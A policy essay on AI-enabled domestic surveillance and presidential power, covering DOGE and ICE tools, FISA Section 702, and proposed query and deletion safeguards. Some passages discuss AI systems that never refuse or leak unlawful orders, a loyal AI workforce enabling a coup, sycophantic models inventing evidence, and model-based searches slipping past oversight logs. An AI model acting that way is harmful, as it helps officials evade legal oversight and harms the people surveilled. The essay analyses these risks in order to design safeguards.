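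Rozenshtein gives staffing figures for only one real program, and they show a smaller, though still large, reduction in staff. In Project Maven, a Defense Department program that uses AI to analyze video, 20 people now do what once took 2,000. That is enough to change what an agency can attempt, but 20 people still know about the work.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

An AI model can process only what the government can get hold of. Phone companies and technology firms carry most private messages, and some services encrypt them so that even the firm can't read them. To get these messages, an agency would need a court order, a willing company or a way of breaking in. Army codebreakers solved the same problem in 1945 by asking three telegraph companies for the messages they carried.

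The government can reach the data it already holds without anyone's help, and agencies sometimes share it illegally. In October 2026, 21 months after DOGE was created, Judge Denise Cote ruled that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, had illegally given DOGE millions of employee records (FedScoop, *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*, 2026). In her view, the government had offered no credible reason why DOGE needed personal information to modernize the agency.

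Computing supply is a weaker limit, at least for text. The nationwide program would process about 4.6 million tokens a second. If one AI chip can handle 5,000 tokens a second (a guess, and the rate depends heavily on the model), about 900 chips would be enough. Phone calls and video would need far more, and so would a model good enough to recognize sarcasm. Private companies own most of the chips and the best models, and they could refuse the work. But an agency can run a freely downloadable model on its own machines, and as Rozenshtein points out, the company that made the model then cannot refuse.

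Errors seriously limit surveillance when a government is looking for a small number of people in a large population. Suppose a system wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent people, which would be very good performance. In a country of 330 million, it would flag 330,000 innocent people. If 1,000 people were planning violence and the system found all of them, only 1 in 331 of the people it flagged would be a real plotter. The FBI conducted 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives over 15 years. A single pass of this system would produce nearly two-thirds that number of false leads. If the error rate applied to each message instead of each person, there would be 13 million false alarms a day.

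This arithmetic protects people much less when a government is looking for its critics, because critics are common. If a fifth of the population, 66 million people, had criticized the president in writing, the same system would flag those 66 million correctly and 264,000 others by mistake. More than 99 percent of its flags would be right, so a tool that is nearly useless against terrorists could work well against an opposition party. An official who mainly wants to frighten people also may not mind the mistakes.

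### How many people have to keep quiet

Cooperation is harder to quantify, but a simple model helps. Suppose *n* people take part in an illegal plan and each independently exposes it with probability *p*. Each person stays silent with probability 1 − *p*, so the plan stays secret with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance that each person exposes the plan | Stays secret with 5 people | With 50 people | With 200 people |
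|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 99.5% | 95% | 82% |
| 1 percent | 95% | 61% | 13% |
| 5 percent | 77% | 8% | less than 0.01% |

If each participant independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing a secret, and AI lets a president cut the number of participants from 200 to five, the chance of keeping the secret rises from 13 to 95 percent. If each participant's chance is only 0.1 percent, the same cut makes much less difference, because 200 people would probably have kept the secret anyway.

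The assumption that each person decides independently whether to talk is doubtful. People in one office hear the same legal assurances and fear the same boss, and whoever runs the plan will try to choose people who won't talk. This correlation makes a leak less likely. Suppose that half of all plans run in offices where nobody would ever talk, and half in offices where each person has a 2 percent chance of talking. The average chance is still 1 percent, but a plan with 200 participants now stays secret 51 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if each person decided independently.

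The telegram program, SHAMROCK, suggests that *p*, the chance that any one person who knows of a program will expose it in a given year, can be very low. SHAMROCK ran for 28 years by the Church Committee's shorter dating. Nobody has published a count of the people who knew, so this estimate assumes 50 at any one time, or 1,400 person-years in total. If *p* had been 1 percent, the program's chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in a million. For a fifty-fifty chance, *p* would have had to be about 0.05 percent.

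That number is uncertain. People still discuss SHAMROCK because it stayed secret for so long, so it makes leaks look rarer than they are. Programs that were never exposed would lower the estimate, but nobody can count them. The participants also had less to expose than it seems, since the telegraph companies didn't know that analysts were reading Americans' messages. So *p* depends on what people know and whether they think it is wrong, and officials can lower it without AI by telling people less.

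AI could help them do this. Someone has to install an AI system, connect it to the data and maintain it, so AI alone doesn't reduce the number of participants to five. But the system may be a general one. Engineers who set up a tool to summarize tips from the public wouldn't have to know that somebody later used it to summarize what journalists had written about the president.

The formula also omits refusal, which can stop a plan that nobody exposes. Hoover could block part of the Huston Plan by refusing because he controlled the FBI's agents. If software can do the agents' work, someone in his position can withhold only the password to it.

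### Forecasts of a president with an obedient workforce

Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove more than an occasional obstacle to presidential control. The unitary executive theory has gained ground at the Supreme Court, but Rozenshtein argues that the real limit on presidents has always been practical. A president can dismiss the head of an agency and still not know what its staff are doing. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a general used to obedience, would give orders as president and find that nothing happened.

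As a remedy, Rozenshtein imagines "TrumpGPT", a model trained on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts. Officials would have to check their memos and decisions against it. The White House would occasionally show the president a sample of its answers and correct the model. A president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could give a presidential "opinion" on wetlands permits or the labeling of organic food. Agencies could also use such models to decide individual cases. If a model scored every asylum application, for instance, a new president could make the scoring harsher or more generous nationwide at once.

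The lecture lists four other ways AI could strengthen presidents: longer-lasting emergency powers, mass propaganda, the use of opaque AI inside secret programs, and "perfect enforcement". The last follows directly from the falling cost of surveillance. Congress wrote harsh penalties expecting officials to pursue only serious cases. If an agency can detect every violation, a president could claim a duty to punish them all. The history suggests a different danger, that the government would detect everyone's violations but punish only the president's opponents. The IRS started tax investigations on political grounds even when it had to pick its targets by hand.

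In O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, three legal scholars set out four risks for the checks on the executive:

- **Fewer refusals.** Human officials may fear prosecution under a later president or have moral objections, and the law protects them if they refuse to break it. An AI agent has none of these reasons to resist unless somebody builds them in.
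- **Fewer leaks.** The public learned about the My Lai massacre, the torture at Abu Ghraib and the NSA programs that Edward Snowden revealed because people on the inside spoke up. Agencies will design their AI systems to keep secrets.
- **Less time for courts.** A judge can stop an unlawful program only while there is still something to stop. If agents finish the job in an afternoon, the victims have to seek a remedy afterwards, which is much harder to get from the federal government.
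- **Hidden authorship.** An agent can act online without showing that it works for the government. The example they give is the hacking of a rival politician.

The FBI also hid its authorship when it sent anonymous letters, but agents had to write each one. Speed and disguise differ from the other two risks because they don't require the government to replace anyone. An agency could keep its entire staff and still act faster than a court can respond.

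*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can withdraw their labor, and that an AI workforce loyal to a single leader would end that dependence. The paper's main concern is armies of autonomous weapons, but it also describes a civilian route, in which a popular president orders AI deployed throughout the executive branch and demands that it put presidential directives first, with minimal legal checks. When officials resign in protest, the president replaces them with more AI.

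A president in the Forethought scenario would still face the kind of scandal that threatened Bush in 2004, but the work would continue even if officials resigned.

Davidson and colleagues think the public and the press will push for AI systems that obey the law, so they don't expect systems to be slavishly loyal by default. That pressure might fail in a war or another crisis, or designers might leave it unclear what a system should do when the law and the president conflict. Their argument also assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in strategy, weapons design and hacking, which they described in April 2025 as far beyond existing systems. A president who only wanted to sort the population by political opinion wouldn't need AI that advanced, so the surveillance risk arrives well before the risk of a coup.

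### Would the president really be in control?

In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 conversation with Rozenshtein, Jack Goldsmith (who drafted a resignation letter in 2004) raised several doubts, including whether a president has stable preferences for a model to learn. That September, US forces had attacked a suspected drug boat near Venezuela and then struck it a second time. Donald Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have ordered it as long as it brought no bad publicity. It's hard to see how a model would settle what the president wanted when he and a scholar of executive power disagree about it.

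Rozenshtein answered that the model only has to do better than the existing officials, and that it would be most useful on obscure questions that no presidential aide ever looks at. That seems right, but it offers little reassurance here, because a president's view of his political enemies is rarely obscure.

Goldsmith also asked what would happen to deliberation. When agencies argue over a decision, they raise facts the president didn't know, which a model of the president's existing views would leave out. Rozenshtein thought it was an open question whether human deliberation adds something that AI can't. Human deliberation often did add something in the history of domestic spying. For example, a system that had learned Hoover's preferences would presumably never have written the 1963 memo that played down Communist influence on black Americans.

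Goldsmith was also very skeptical that the US government was competent to build anything like this within three to five years, and Rozenshtein agreed about the all-embracing version. Part of that doubt is already outdated. Rozenshtein was describing agents that could work alone for five to fifteen minutes, and a year later agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But the government still has trouble buying and installing software.

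Rozenshtein was willing to call AI's effect on presidential power a difference of degree, with AI as the latest in a line of technologies that includes Lincoln's telegraph. He said that even a president who was 10 percent more powerful would be a big change, and Goldsmith found this version of the argument much easier to defend. The evidence also supports it best. A safeguard against this kind of change only has to assume that a few more orders are carried out, not that the government is fully automated.

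The more fundamental argument for AI in government is democratic. Voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy, so Goldsmith asked why more presidential control would be bad if the AI obeys the law. O'Keefe and colleagues accept much of this argument and say that letting presidents carry out their policies more effectively would have significant benefits. Rozenshtein mainly replied that people should imagine a president they can't stand having that power. He thought the rest of the dispute was about whether democracy means rule by the winner of the last election or a balance between the president, Congress and permanent officials.

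The democratic case for officials carrying out a president's orders is strong for most of what the government does. If voters choose a president who promised stricter rules on wetlands, officials have little justification for quietly ignoring those rules. The case is much weaker for surveillance of the president's opponents, because that interferes with the next election. Lyndon Johnson's request for name checks on Barry Goldwater's staff was an order from an elected president, and a perfectly responsive FBI would have carried it out faster.

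Power may also end up with someone other than the president. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) draws this idea from imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide everything but relied on others to tell them which matters needed a decision. Tang emperors had palace eunuchs carry military orders because the civil service was too slow, and the eunuchs gradually gained the power to choose which reports the emperor saw first. Niu expects something similar from software that retrieves and ranks records and drafts decisions for a busy official to sign. Whoever sets up that software would have considerable power over those decisions without holding office.

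Niu also finds that between 2016 and 2024, countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, and takes this as a sign that such governments deal with their failures quietly. But they may just have fewer failures, and the correlation fits both explanations. The historical argument is more convincing, partly because the United States has its own example. Hoover decided what went into the FBI's files and which parts of them reached the White House, and he outlasted presidents. A technician who tunes the model that every agency must consult could have some of the same advantages without needing thousands of employees.

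In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, thinks Rozenshtein has the direction wrong. DiNapoli expects the bigger change to come from information moving up to the president, through a single model in the Oval Office that draws on every agency and has separate agents for subjects such as defense and the Treasury. The agencies hid programs from presidents, and such a model would address that problem but might not solve it. A search of the NSA's regular files would have found no trace of the watch-list reports.

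DiNapoli also warns about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model might have given Johnson and Nixon the proof of foreign influence on protesters that human analysts couldn't find.

Given these objections, a president is less likely to get perfect control, but the people under surveillance are little better off. Someone on a watch list is harmed about as much whether the president or the system's operator put them there. A safeguard therefore has to bind the people who run the system as well as the president.

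### AI in hiring and grant decisions, 2025–26

A model that speaks for the president throughout the government is still a forecast. The nearest thing to it was DOGE's treatment of federal employees in early 2025. The administration emailed staff an invitation to resign, and later emailed them again to ask what they had achieved that week. In the lecture, Rozenshtein stated as fact that DOGE had used Llama 2, a free model from Meta, to classify replies to the first email, and had used AI to judge from replies to the second whether people's work was essential. Some weeks later he was more cautious, telling Goldsmith that he was relying on press reports and didn't know how far DOGE had got. This is decent evidence of an attempt to screen employees by machine, but not that anyone used AI to search their emails for disloyalty, which Rozenshtein presents only as a possible next step.

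In January 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). ICE had not yet finished testing the tool or assessing its effects. NBC News had reported that an error in an AI résumé tool sent ICE recruits to offices without training, though it isn't clear whether this was the same tool. In August, the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably doesn't need the extra precautions that apply to riskier systems, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

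The administration also asked applicants for federal jobs how they would advance the president's agenda. A federal judge paused use of the question in September 2026, according to FedScoop's *Court blocks OPM ‘loyalty question’ from use in agency job applications* (2026). People could read the answers without AI, but at the price assumed earlier, a model could score a million answers of 300 tokens each for $300.

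DOGE's cancellation of federal grants is a better-documented case of AI helping a small team sort people's work by its politics. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that DOGE staff described using ChatGPT and keywords connected with diversity programs to decide what to cut, and that a judge ruled the terminations unlawful in May 2026. The American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the association and its fellow plaintiffs in a suit over humanities grants obtained internal records and questioned people under oath about what DOGE's staff had done. If an AI agent had picked the grants without supervision, the plaintiffs would have had fewer people to question.

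### AI in surveillance, 2025–26

Much of the public evidence on surveillance comes from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, because the law requires it to publish a yearly inventory of its AI. The January 2026 inventory listed more than 200 active uses, nearly 37 percent more than the previous July, and ICE had added about 25 of them. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) found more uses in law enforcement than in any other category. The inventory leaves out classified and sensitive systems, so it doesn't cover secret intelligence work. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of the inventory's risk management fields appear to be empty.

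Some AI tools reduce the kind of clerical work that once slowed the FBI. ICE uses a language model to summarize each tip from the public and help staff identify urgent cases, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. Human analysts still review the tips. Such a tool would have been useful to the FBI in the 1960s, and might be useful to an agency that receives many tips about its critics.

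Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE and border agents have used since May 2025 to identify people by their faces and fingerprints. It draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have used it on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Agents do not give people a chance to decline. DHS keeps the photographs for 15 years, regardless of the person's citizenship or whether the photograph matches a record, according to a department document quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

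The app also makes mistakes. Hendrix cites a case, documented by the news site 404 Media, in which the app misidentified the same woman twice during a raid, although ICE had described its results as "definitive". FedScoop reported that when DHS published the inventory, ICE had been using the app for eight months without finishing an impact assessment or creating a way for people to appeal.

ICE's monitoring of social media comes closest to the old political files. *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program* (Schwenk, 2025) reported in October 2025 that the agency had bought surveillance software from Zignal Labs, which the Pentagon and the Israeli military also use. In December 2026 the *Christian Science Monitor* and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published an investigation of ICE documents. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly*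 (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the agency wanted contractors to watch "all social media activities" in real time and send daily summaries of "negative references to ICE". ICE's stated purpose was to identify threats to its operations.

*UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that contractors may build profiles that include people's locations and deleted messages. One document noted that people could opt out by not posting, according to *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026). A request to contractors shows what an agency wants, but not how many people they have profiled or how much of the work AI does. Still, an agency that orders daily reports on criticism of itself is doing much more than looking for violence.

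ELITE, a tool that the software company Palantir built for ICE, shows how such systems can fall outside the government's own rules. It uses generative AI to extract addresses from arrest records and warrants. According to 404 Media, which obtained the user guide, it also maps potential deportation targets, with a file on each person and a score for how reliable the address is. Federal rules presume that AI in law enforcement is "high-impact" and needs extra precautions, but officials can decide that a particular use is not. DHS did so for 46 of its active uses, including ELITE. It argued that ELITE only produces addresses and that nobody relies mainly on those to make decisions. That argument is hard to accept when the addresses help agents choose which neighborhoods to raid.

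ICE let new recruits use restricted information in ELITE, a Palantir app, before they had passed background checks, and the government never published the privacy assessment that the law requires for the app, according to *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026). Some of the data on ELITE's map comes from the Department of Health and Human Services.

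## Limiting the data the government may hold and search

ICE's ELITE app can map addresses from health department records only because one department passed those records to another. A rule against the transfer would have applied before anyone had to refuse an order or notice an abuse. It would also have worked as well against an AI agent as against a human analyst, since neither can analyze data the agency doesn't have. Congress has written rules of this kind since 1974, but some of their exceptions are broad enough to allow the conduct Congress wanted to prevent.

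### The Privacy Act and its exceptions

Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974, four months after Nixon resigned. Lawmakers worried about secret files and computers that could combine them. They started from the principle that information collected for one purpose should not be used for another without the person's consent. Under the Act, an agency may collect only what its work requires, and it must publish a notice of each system of records it keeps. It also needs a person's written consent to disclose a record, unless one of a dozen exceptions applies. The Act protects citizens and permanent residents.

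One clause of the Act deals directly with political files. An agency may not keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights unless a statute or the person concerned allows it, or the record is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". The FBI and the CIA can exempt their files from much of the Act, but not from this clause. But the law enforcement exception is broad. The FBI of the 1960s would have said that it covered all its files on suspected subversives.

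The exceptions for sharing are also broad. Officials may give a record to any colleague in their agency who needs it for work. They may disclose it outside the agency for a "routine use", meaning a purpose compatible with the one for which it was collected. The agency itself writes the notice that lists its routine uses.

People who sue under the Act often get little. In 2012 the Supreme Court limited damages to provable financial losses, which few people suffer when an official reads their file. The Act lets a judge order an agency to correct a record or show it to its subject, but doesn't authorize an order to stop sharing it. Plaintiffs who want such an order usually have to rely on other laws.

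### Merging federal databases, 2025–26

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data, in order to find waste and fraud. The aim is reasonable, because an agency can't easily tell that it is paying a dead person if another agency holds the death records. But linking agencies' records also lets an official look up someone's job, benefits, taxes and address together.

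The courts have not settled how far agencies may go in sharing and using personal data. Judge Cote ruled against OPM's transfer of employee records to DOGE, but the Supreme Court let DOGE use Social Security data while the lawsuit over that access continued. In August 2025, a federal judge in California stopped immigration officials from using Medicaid data, but that December the judge let them use basic details such as addresses.

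The Tax Reform Act of 1976 gives tax records stronger protection. In April 2025 the IRS nevertheless agreed to give ICE the addresses of people ICE wanted to deport. A federal judge in Washington refused to block the agreement that May. In November another judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, halted the sharing as probably illegal, but the IRS had already given ICE about 47,000 addresses.

These rulings came late. A court can order officials to delete their copies, but by then they may have used the data to fire someone or find someone's house. AI gives courts even less time to act before that happens. A safeguard for databases therefore has to prevent the copying.

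### How Section 702 collects Americans' messages

The government's largest known stores of private messages come from foreign intelligence programs. Section 702 of FISA is the best documented. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, publishes an outline of the official procedure, and Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains what happens to Americans' messages along the way:

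1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the FISA Court to approve categories of foreign intelligence for up to a year, along with rules for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the results.
2. The NSA chooses the targets, who must be foreigners it reasonably believes to be abroad. No judge reviews the individual choices, and there were nearly 350,000 targets in 2025.
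3. American phone and internet companies must hand over the communications of each target, whom the government identifies by something like an email address.
4. The agencies store these communications, including the targets' messages to and from Americans, which they call "incidental" collection. They must delete most of the Americans' information after five years, with exceptions.
5. Analysts query the stored messages. They may search for an American by name or email address without a warrant.

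The NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it holds. The fifth step is the most controversial because it lets investigators avoid the warrant requirement. The FBI needs a warrant to get an American's emails from the email company, but if the American has written to a target, the FBI may be able to read those emails in its own database without one.

Courts disagree about whether the Constitution allows the government to query its database for an American without a warrant. As Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) recounts, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Hasbajrami* in 2019 that querying the data is a separate Fourth Amendment event from collecting it. In 2025 the trial court in the same case held that a query for an American requires a warrant. It compared the database to a phone that the police have lawfully seized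 but still need a warrant to search. The FISA Court has taken a different view.

### What the query figures leave out

According to ODNI, the FBI made 119,383 queries about Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The annual number fell 94 percent from 2022 to 2025, despite rising by about a third in the last year.

Many of the earlier searches broke the rules. The encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* reports more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists some of the people agents looked up without a proper basis, including protesters from across the political spectrum, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

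Congress responded in April 2024 with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA). ODNI's *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy* (2026) says that FBI staff must now justify each query about an American in writing and get an attorney's approval before running it. The FBI may copy Section 702 data into its own systems only if the target is relevant to an open national security investigation.

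RISAA also banned queries made purely to find evidence of a crime. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) that the ban changed little, because agents can usually give a foreign intelligence purpose as well. At the same time, RISAA expanded surveillance by letting the government demand help from almost any business with access to communications equipment. A lawyer advising the FISA Court warned that this could include landlords.

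Whether the 2024 rules worked depends partly on what counts as a query. Klein (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the Justice Department's inspector general had found that improper queries had fallen substantially. Goitein (2026), a Brennan Center lawyer, answered that the FBI had also searched the data by a method it did not track or audit.

That method was a "filtering" tool. Justice Department overseers discovered in August 2024 that FBI staff were using it to find Americans' messages without counting the searches, recording reasons or getting approval. According to the Brennan Center, the department shut the tool down in early 2025, but press reports indicate that the FBI then used a similar one, as did the NSA and the CIA. Klein may be right about the searches the FBI counted, but nobody outside the agencies can tell how many others there were or whom they concerned.

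Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, wrote in a June letter to colleagues that searches in the category that includes politicians, activists and journalists more than tripled in 2025 (Wyden, 2026). He added that the FBI had refused to explain the increase. The letter gives no totals, so the increase may have started from a small number.

### The lapse of Section 702 in June 2026

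Congress let Section 702 expire on June 12, 2026. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats had turned against renewal after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. Senator Ron Wyden accused Pulte of leading bogus mortgage fraud investigations into Democrats who had criticized Trump.

The expiry did not stop the collection. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that any order already in force continues until its own expiry date. The FISA Court had renewed the program on March 17, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027. Until then, companies must still comply and remain protected from lawsuits.

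After that date the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. It could not realistically do that for 350,000 people. Two Republican committee chairs have therefore urged the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. The government already collects intelligence under Executive Order 12333 without a judge's approval. According to Just Security, the NSA once used that order to record nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and keep the recordings for 30 days. A new order that authorized collection inside the United States would revive the 2004 dispute over whether a president can override FISA.

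In November 2026, supporters of Section 702 were trying to renew it before the new Congress took office. Democrats had won both chambers, and many of them wanted stricter rules. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, favored acting quickly because he expected "a very different 702" to emerge in early 2027. Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). As of November 20, the dispute was unresolved and the program was still running under the March court approval.

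The public can't read the court ruling that keeps the warrantless FISA surveillance program going. According to The American Prospect (2026), the judge renewed the program but objected to the agencies' filtering tools. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for the ruling to be published by May 15, but it wasn't. EPIC, a privacy group, has sued for its release, and Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that withholding it is illegal.

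### Buying data that would otherwise need a warrant

Agencies can also buy information about Americans from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data, including detailed location histories and browsing records. Many of these records come from phone apps. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, FBI director Kash Patel confirmed in March 2026 that the Bureau buys Americans' data, and he would not deny that this includes location data.

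The main Supreme Court decision on such data is *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators looking into a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of phone location records for a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, under a court order that required less than probable cause. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their expectation of privacy in information they give to a company. The Court held, five to four, that the government needed a warrant. The majority reasoned that people can hardly live without a phone, so they don't really share their location voluntarily.

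The Court called its decision narrow. The decision concerned records that the government had forced a phone company to produce, and it expressly did not address collection for foreign affairs and national security. The Court did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records, and according to the foundation, no court has decided that since.

Agencies therefore argue that a purchase needs no warrant, because the seller is willing. The argument has some force, since it seems odd to forbid the police to buy what an advertiser can. But the police can arrest people and an advertiser can't, and the seller's willingness doesn't mean that the person whose movements are for sale has consented. The reasoning in *Carpenter* supports requiring a warrant, though a designer of safeguards shouldn't count on the Court extending it.

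### What changes when a model does the searching

The query rules assume that an analyst types in a name, which the system can log so that an auditor can later ask why the analyst searched for it. Just Security points out that a language model matches meanings and doesn't need a name. If an analyst asks who is organizing a protest, the model can identify someone whose messages never contain the word "protest". The model has in effect searched everyone's messages, but no American's name appears in the log as a search term.

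Query counts also become much less informative. One instruction to a model could affect more Americans than all 7,413 queries the FBI recorded in 2025, yet it would add only one to the total, or nothing if the agency calls it filtering.

Other privacy rules have similar problems. Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name must file a request. A model that compares several reports may identify the person without a request or an obvious record.

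The five-year storage limit is also vulnerable because a senior official can approve keeping material longer for foreign intelligence reasons. A model could write such justifications for millions of messages, far more than the official could check. Models also generate false statements, so a file may include opinions that its subject never held.

AI could improve compliance in some respects. Software can record every step it takes, which human analysts rarely do, and a second model could check each justification. But the filtering tools show that an agency may fail to record its searches even when the technology makes recording easy. A bill introduced in April 2026 would at least require a report on how AI gets access to FISA data before the privacy rules apply. The Lobby News' *S. 4402* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee.

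### The Government Surveillance Reform Act

The most detailed proposal for stronger limits is the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bipartisan bill that Wyden, the Republican senator Mike Lee and others introduced in March 2026. It would protect Americans anywhere in the world and everyone inside the United States. It would also renew Section 702 until April 2030, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Lee (2026).

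| Safeguard | What the bill would do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants for queries | Require a warrant or FISA order before officials read the contents of messages that a query finds, including messages they collected outside FISA | Officials could still see who contacted whom |
| Ban on purchases | Stop federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers | Agencies could still buy most data that comes from lawfully obtained public sources |
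| Deletion | Require deletion within five years of protected people's messages that nobody has found to contain foreign intelligence | A model could supply the findings that justify keeping them |
| Records of queries | Log the search terms, date, employee and reason | A search that doesn't count as a query would go unrecorded |
| Separate databases | Nothing on combining the records that agencies already hold | Agencies could continue merging them |

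The exception for public sources matters for political surveillance because, depending on how courts read it, an agency might still be able to buy profiles that a contractor built from people's social media posts.

The bill's definition of "query" comes closer to covering AI than existing law does, but it needs more work. It defines a query as "the use of 1 or more terms", by hand or automatically, to retrieve information. It expressly includes searches within a subset of the data, which should cover the filtering tools. The warrant rule applies if a term is associated with a protected person, or if a significant purpose of the query is to find information about one. A question about who is organizing a protest in Chicago would probably qualify, if a court accepted its words as "terms".

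A model could instead read all new messages overnight and write a morning report on threats to public order. A government lawyer could say that no query took place, because nobody entered a search term or asked about a particular person. Given the filtering episode, there is little reason to expect the agencies to reject that interpretation.

The warrant rule is also ambiguous about whether a model's reading of the messages counts as access. It forbids an "officer or employee" to access them, so an official might read only the model's conclusion that someone is an organizer and claim never to have accessed the messages behind it. Another clause attributes automated access to the employee who caused it, which suggests that a model's reading counts, but the ban itself should be explicit.

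A better definition of a query would depend on the system's output. For example, it could cover any process, human or automated, that selects, ranks, summarizes or infers information about a protected person and makes the result available to an official or to another system that acts on it. The overnight report would then count as a separate query for each protected person in it, and officials would need authority for each query before running the model.

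Agencies have to process messages automatically for harmless reasons, such as translating them, removing spam or finding Americans' messages in order to delete them. The definition would permit this as long as the results about protected people were not passed on. It would still restrict some useful analysis, and drafters would have to decide what happens when a model used to search for a foreign spy finds an American accomplice. They could let the model report that it has found something but withhold the American's identity and messages until a judge approves their release.

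Congress could bar agencies from copying one another's records in bulk unless a statute specifically permits it. The agency that collected the data could also control access to it and answer individual queries without handing over the whole database. DOGE was mistakenly given permissions at the Treasury, which shows why technical controls matter as well as the law. If the system required both agencies to approve access, such a mistake or a single obliging administrator would be less dangerous.

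Keeping agencies' data separate can do serious harm. Before the September 11 attacks, the CIA knew that two of the future hijackers were al-Qaeda suspects who could travel to the United States, but the FBI didn't start looking for them until late August 2001. The delay is a good reason to share information about particular suspects quickly, but a much weaker reason to copy the health or employment records of millions of people who are not suspects.

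Deleting data gives the best protection against misuse by a future president. A new administration can quickly rewrite the rules for searching records, but it can't search records that no longer exist. Johnson could get name checks on Goldwater's staff because the FBI had kept decades of files. A deletion rule would have to cover backups and any model an agency has trained on the data, since a model can retain parts of the data after the originals are deleted.

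### Speed and missed threats

The intelligence agencies' main objection is that a warrant requirement would make them miss threats. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in December 2023 that the requirement would amount to a "de facto ban" on queries about Americans. Agents often run a query at the start of an investigation, when they have a suspicious phone number and little else, so they can't show probable cause. Wray said that even when they could show it, preparing the application would take too long. Klein also urged Congress not to require a court order, arguing that the 2024 reforms were working.

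Few people dispute that Section 702 as a whole is valuable. ODNI credits it with 77 percent of the FBI's technical reporting on Russia, and even Wyden called it "undeniably a useful tool" in the Senate speech *FISA* (2026). But most of that value could come from reading foreigners' messages, which the bill would still allow without individual warrants. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found in 2023 that the agencies had not shown that searches for Americans were nearly as valuable as the program overall.

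The bill's exceptions address part of the objection about speed. Officials could read messages without a warrant if they reasonably believed that someone faced an imminent threat of death or serious injury, but they would have to explain the decision to the FISA Court and Congress within 14 days. They also wouldn't need a warrant if the American consented, which would help when that person is the victim of a foreign plot, or if they were defending against a cyberattack. The number of cases looks manageable too. The FBI recorded 7,413 queries in 2025, about 20 a day, and only those that returned messages would need a warrant. The real number could be higher because some searches weren't counted.

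The objection about early leads is harder to answer. A foreign spy may spend years cultivating an American official, which is serious but poses no imminent threat of injury. The FBI might need to read their messages to find the evidence that would justify a warrant. Under the bill, the FBI could still see from the metadata that the two were in contact and investigate by other means, but it would probably miss some cases or find them later.

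The FBI may be able to manage with far fewer queries. The number it recorded fell by 95 percent between 2022 and 2024, and none of the agencies' defenders cited here points to a resulting attack. This evidence is weak because the filtering tools may have replaced some of the missing queries and the public might never hear about a missed spy. The agencies could strengthen their case by showing Congress, in secret if necessary, the investigations in which a query about an American found a threat they could not have found with a warrant.

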